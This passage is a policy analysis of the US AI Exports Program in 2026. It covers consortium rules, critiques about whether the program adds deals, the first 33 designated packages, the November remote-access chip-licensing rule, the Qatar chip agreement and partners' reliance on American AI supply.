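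The notice places no duty on the buying country, so its government does not have to remove Chinese equipment, adopt American standards or buy all five layers. The ban on Chinese models applies only to what the consortium offers, so a ministry could buy American servers and install Alibaba's Qwen on them itself.

Buyers may still take on obligations through contracts or the conditions of an export license. Simpson Thacher thought the government might make licenses conditional on cutting ties with Chinese AI companies. The America First Policy Institute suggests that Commerce could require data centers built with the program's support to run American models, and enforce this with technical checks. Such a requirement would be hard to reconcile with Kratsios's promise that buyers would own the technology.

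### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Before the June deadline, Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil argued in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program might mostly claim credit for deals that American companies would have made anyway. They support its basic aim and worry that Chinese AI could spread through developing countries as Chinese 5G equipment did. But they object that Commerce named no priority markets and left companies to choose their own.

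Companies have good reason to choose markets where they already expect to sell. Consensus Drift argues that this would steer the program toward places where government help matters least. Commerce may have avoided a list of priority countries because the Diffusion Rule's country groups had angered allies. But that rule restricted exports, whereas this program would offer priority countries help.

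Both critiques cite a planned 250-megawatt data center in South Korea, a joint project of the American company Reflection AI and the retailer Shinsegae. South Korea is a close ally where American technology companies already do plenty of business. Just Security calls the data center the first project marketed as part of the program. But it is weak evidence of how Commerce would choose packages. The deal came before the program was operating, and Consensus Drift notes that the Korean press labeled it part of the program but the US government did not explicitly do so.

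Winter-Levy and Tawil recommend that Commerce publish a list of large, strategically important countries at risk of depending on Chinese technology. They also want fuller selection criteria. For on-demand deals, they propose that companies identify the specific obstacle blocking a sale and explain how federal help would remove it, and that officials check these claims. In a few cases, the government could start the process itself by turning a foreign buyer's needs into a request for proposals. The buyer would then choose among competing American offers.

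IFP had already shown how Commerce might draw up a list of countries. It looked for large economies with more than 50 million people, substantial Chinese technological influence and a habit of hedging between the United States and China. Eleven countries met these criteria. IFP excluded Mexico and Pakistan and recommended the other nine, including Brazil and Indonesia.

Some deals need government help because they are bad investments, which makes it risky to seek out deals that need help, as Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge. IFP gives the example of a 1-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya with support from both governments. More than a year after the announcement, construction had reportedly not begun, partly because demand was too low.

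Commerce said proposals would generally have a stronger case if they targeted markets with proven demand where US involvement could influence a choice between American and Chinese technology. This is only a preference, and Commerce can approve a package for any foreign market. Its ordinary support for exporters is stricter. Under the International Trade Administration's *Policy Requirements for U.S. Advocacy*, officials will lobby for an American bid only if it faces, or is likely to face, foreign competition. Commerce applies that test to a particular deal, which a pre-set consortium does not need to have yet. The best time to ask whether federal help is necessary may therefore be after designation, when a consortium requests support for a specific sale.

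The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a broader case for the program, arguing that the country with the largest community of users and developers will win, as Nvidia did partly because so many programmers use its CUDA software. It also cites Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, which built Chinese AI models into its phones. The institute claims that more than 40 percent of African smartphone users now get Chinese models by default, but that figure does not measure how many of them use the models.

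On this view, government support can be worthwhile even for a deal that would have happened anyway, if the support adds American models to a sale of chips or brings stricter security. But the institute agrees that the program's incentives are too weak to persuade large companies to pursue strategic markets. It wants EXIM and DFC to reserve up to a quarter of their lending and investment capacity, about $75 billion, for the program. DFC's limit has risen to $205 billion, but both agencies must also finance projects in areas such as energy and critical minerals.

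### Evidence that a deal was additional

A deal is additional if, without government help, it would not have happened or would have been smaller or later. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) proposed reserving public money for strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver.

EXIM's *Additionality Guidelines and Checklist* (2020) sets out the evidence the bank's loan officers should look for. They might identify a foreign competitor that could supply the same product and document that private lenders would not offer workable terms. They can also record competition from China, preferably with written proof such as a rival bid. But much of this evidence comes from the exporter or the buyer, and both benefit if the bank concludes they need its help.

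The dates of negotiations would help show whether the AI program made a difference to a sale. If a buyer was ready to sign and had financing before the consortium applied, federal help probably changed little. If a bank had refused to lend and then agreed after DFC offered insurance, the case that the sale depended on federal help would be much stronger. Letters of intent can be ambiguous evidence, because they show real demand but also that a sale was already under way.

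IFP, drawing on a memo by Tawil and Winter-Levy, suggests a simple measure that credits the program with computing capacity in proportion to its share of a project's financing. If the government put $1 into a $10 billion data center, the program would get almost no credit. But it would also get almost no credit for a quick licence decision or an ambassador's call that rescued a deal, because neither involves financing. IFP therefore recommends adapting the broader methods of development banks, which also consider whether support changed a project's timing or attracted other investors.

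The best evidence would come from comparing similar exports with and without support. *EXIM's Exit* (Matray, Müller and colleagues, 2025) does this for 2015 to 2019, when a political dispute largely shut the bank down and its support fell by 84 percent. The paper compares American products that had relied on EXIM with other American products, and with the same kinds of goods that other rich countries sold to the same destinations. Each $1 of lost support reduced exports by about $4.50.

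The America First Policy Institute cites this figure to show that public financing can have a large effect. But the effect was strongest for companies that had trouble raising money and for sales to countries with weak legal systems or underdeveloped financial markets. Companies with easier access to capital barely changed their investment. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for using the program to help a small software company sell in a risky market than for using it to help a large cloud company sell in South Korea.

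A similar study of the AI program would need data on comparable deals outside it and on what happened to each package after designation. The notice does not require consortia to report their results.

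## The first 33 packages and the chip controls, July to December 2026

Companies had submitted 78 proposals by the time the first application round closed on 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department designated 33 packages. It may have rejected the other 45 proposals or still be reviewing some of them.

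Only 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, because several lead more than one. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake among these anchor members.

The decisions came later than the call for proposals had suggested. The Commerce Department intended to decide within 60 days of finding a proposal complete, so a consortium that submitted a complete proposal on the last day could have expected an answer by about 20 September. The announcement came eight weeks after that. Commerce may still have met its target if it spent the summer asking for missing documents and did not accept the proposals as complete until 17 September or later. But a consortium with a complete proposal in April would have waited about seven months for the announcement.

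### "Super Intelligence" and national champions

The program had a new name by then. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order's purpose as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". He signed it hours after a White House lunch on the risks of AI with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

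According to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order covers agencies' official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but doesn't change existing laws. Commerce's planned gateway for exporters, for example, is now the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The new term is confusing because an "SI chip" in a Commerce document is an AI chip, while researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything.

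"National champion" also has two meanings. Stan mentions reports that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would soon become American "AI national champions". In the export program, National Champion Enterprises are foreign companies, so the three American companies do not need that status to take part.

### What the packages offer

Salesforce, best known for software that manages customer relationships, is selling AI agents. Stan reports that the agents run through Salesforce's Agentforce platform, on its own xGen models and models from other companies. Informatica handles data governance. The whole package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, using US infrastructure.

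Salesforce has products for the data, model and application layers, but it does not make chips or servers, so whether its package passes the 51 percent hardware test depends on other manufacturers' equipment. The largest supplier in each layer must also be a consortium member, so Salesforce may need a hardware or cloud partner. Models from other companies must also meet the ownership rules.

The location of the "US infrastructure" also matters. If the data centers are in the United States, a foreign ministry would have to send its data there, although Kratsios had said in New Delhi that governments could keep sensitive data at home. If they are American-owned but in the buyer's country, the data could stay there, but US legal orders could still reach it.

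Three other anchor members have reportedly put together very different offers:

| Anchor member | Reported offer | Main question under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| AMD, a chipmaker | 11 packages, some with Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, Japan's NTT or Canada's Cohere | What the foreign partners supply, and in which markets |
| Nvidia | One package with more than 50 companies | Which companies are the main suppliers in each layer |
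| OpenAI | One package with no other members, sold as a managed service | Whether OpenAI counts as the main supplier of hardware and cloud |

If AMD leads 11 packages, it leads a third of the 33. Its foreign partners could be an advantage with governments that want a local company involved, but the rules limit what those partners can do. HUMAIN could supply the largest share of the hardware only in a package for Saudi Arabia, and only if it has champion status. Cohere, which develops AI models, could likewise supply a closed model only in its home market, unless Americans own at least 51 percent of the company.

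Nvidia's package would let buyers choose among more than 50 suppliers. Kratsios had justified the program partly by arguing that foreign governments struggle to navigate American companies' many separate products. A ministry using the package could have much the same problem unless Nvidia narrows the choice to a few standard combinations.

OpenAI's package would be much simpler, because in a managed service the supplier runs the system and the customer pays to use it. This is close to the turnkey approach that has helped Chinese companies sell abroad. But a sole member has to be the largest supplier in all five layers, and OpenAI relies on chips from other companies. The package would fit the rules if Commerce counts the computing power included in the service as OpenAI's own supply. The buyer would have little control over the system and would depend on OpenAI to keep it running.

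Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the designations as evidence of American strength, calling the United States "the global leader in trusted SI research, development, and innovation". According to Stan, Salesforce said its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. This suggests the company can deliver what it offers, but also that it can find foreign government customers without the program.

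### Single deals, without the full stack

On 30 November, two weeks after naming the packages, the Commerce Department opened the program to on-demand consortia, which it defines as teams that companies form in response to a specific export opportunity. These consortia have to supply only the layers that the deal requires. For example, if a health ministry already has servers and wants an American model and a diagnostic application, a consortium can apply without including hardware.

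The two kinds of consortium go through the same selection process, according to Mondaq's *US Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. In both cases, the Secretary of Commerce decides after consulting the same officials, and a successful applicant can get priority in licence reviews. But an on-demand consortium has an actual deal for officials to examine. They can ask whether the buyer has a Chinese offer or financing, and whether a missing licence is holding up the sale. The answers would help address the objection that the program supports deals that would happen anyway.

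However, the new route weakens the original case for selling a full stack. A buyer could use it to get American chips and then install a Chinese model. Buyers can already take only part of a pre-set package, but the consortium selling it must offer an American option at every layer, while an on-demand consortium can offer only hardware.

Companies could also get help with foreign sales before the program existed. Commerce's Advocacy Center lobbies foreign governments on behalf of American bidders. In October 2026, the department's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited this advocacy with more than $383 billion in deals since 20 January 2025, over five times the $73.4 billion for the same period under Biden. Commerce published that total before it had designated any packages, so it is not evidence that designation works. The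 total also counts the full value of deals that had government support, and companies might have won some of them without it.

The program promises designated consortia faster licences and referrals for loans, so better measures would be how long they wait for a licence compared with similar exporters and how many of their referrals lead to financing.

### The November chip rule

Licences became more important when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, three days after the designations. It targets a gap in the existing controls, under which a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced American chips but could rent time on the same chips in a data center in another country.

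The rule closes this gap by regulating exports to the data center. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centers that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading customers across several sites.

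The rule also applies when a data center changes how it uses chips it already has. If an operator in Kenya bought chips to serve local banks and later rented them to a Chinese AI developer, it would need a licence once it went over the threshold. Operators have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online stores, are exempt.

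Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence. Those that continue without one could lose access to future exports. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier such arrangements, so some operators may also worry about past business.

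The second major change is that BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS cited a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

Under this exemption, Microsoft can import chips for a data center in Indonesia without a licence, but an Indonesian telecom company building the same data center needs one. The rule therefore favors American ownership in some of the countries where the program was supposed to offer sovereignty. It is harder there to keep Kratsios's promise that American companies would build the technology and partner countries would own it.

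At the same time, the rule makes designation more useful. A consortium selling to an Indonesian company now needs a licence, and the program can move its application up the queue, though BIS could still refuse it. IAPS had expected the program to be most attractive in countries where chips need a licence, and more countries are now in that group. Indonesia and Brazil were also among the nine countries that IFP had recommended as priorities.

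The rule also puts pressure on governments it does not directly regulate, including those that have never bought a designated package. Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system as possible responses. It could also add the people and companies involved to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

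### Qatar's agreement

On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Commerce did not present the deal as part of the export program. Up to 100,000 of the chips can go to QAI, the national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. These figures are upper limits, not orders.

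Unlike designation, the agreement gives Qatar a quantity of chips that Washington has said it will authorize over a fixed period. In return, the deal sets rules on physical and remote access to the chips and requires "Know Your Customer" checks, which establish who is really using a service. BIS will monitor compliance. Commerce said earlier deals in the region contained similar requirements.

The documents therefore place most of the duties outside the program:

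| Instrument | Who has to comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | The consortium | Follow the program's rules on ownership and content |
| November chip rule | Exporters and data center operators | Get licences where needed, and check who owns and uses what |
| Qatar agreement | Those receiving chips under the deal | Control access, check customers and accept monitoring |

Designating a package imposes no conditions on the buying government, but a government that wants advanced chips may have to let American officials decide who can use its data centers. This requirement is more about keeping the technology from China than persuading partners to adopt American ways of governing AI.

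### Can partners rely on American supply?

A change in export rules can cut off a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it does not switch off chips that a buyer already has. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The 19-day interruption overlapped with the end of the program's application window, so companies were finishing proposals for foreign governments to rely on American AI while foreign customers could not use two of the best American models.

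Official policy gave buyers little warning. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from the same month, credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The order set up a voluntary framework for the government to see top models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, because the government also used its export powers against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of another model.

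Critics of this approach argue that it encourages partners to hedge. If a tax office builds its services on an American model, a suspension of less than three weeks could coincide with the filing deadline. Its government might therefore keep an open-weight model in reserve, possibly a Chinese one, or pay for a domestic alternative. The French president publicly drew a similar lesson after the withdrawal.

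The withdrawal's effect is hard to measure. India started its domestic computing and model programs before June 2026, so the withdrawal did not cause them, though it gave their supporters a good example. CNAS's figures are suggestive at best. The rise in national AI projects with no disclosed foreign partner came in a period that includes the withdrawal, but governments usually take more than a few months to plan a data center, so they probably made many of these decisions earlier.

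The November rule supports the critics' case more directly. BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November and put it into effect three days later, leaving public comments until afterwards, with a deadline of 19 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, companies had generally anticipated some of the changes but not others. BIS allowed a conditional 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. A company that had spent months designing a package for Brazil could still have learned in the week of its designation that its Brazilian customer now needed a licence.

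The government responds that the danger justifies the disruption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that Chinese access to large amounts of computing power could help develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. Rented chips can serve these purposes as well as owned ones. When BIS announced the rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and helped write it, so pressure for tighter controls also came from outside the department that runs the export program.

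Remote access seems to matter to Chinese developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centers, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). There is also a reasonable case for acting quickly, because a long notice period would give Chinese companies time to rent or move as much computing power as they could.

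These arguments support controlling Chinese access more strongly than they support leaving partners uncertain about their own access. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five that now need chip licences, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Commerce Secretary also chooses the packages that American diplomats promote. A government negotiating with a designated consortium therefore has good reason to settle in the contract who pays if a licence is late or never arrives, and what will keep its services running if an American model becomes unavailable.
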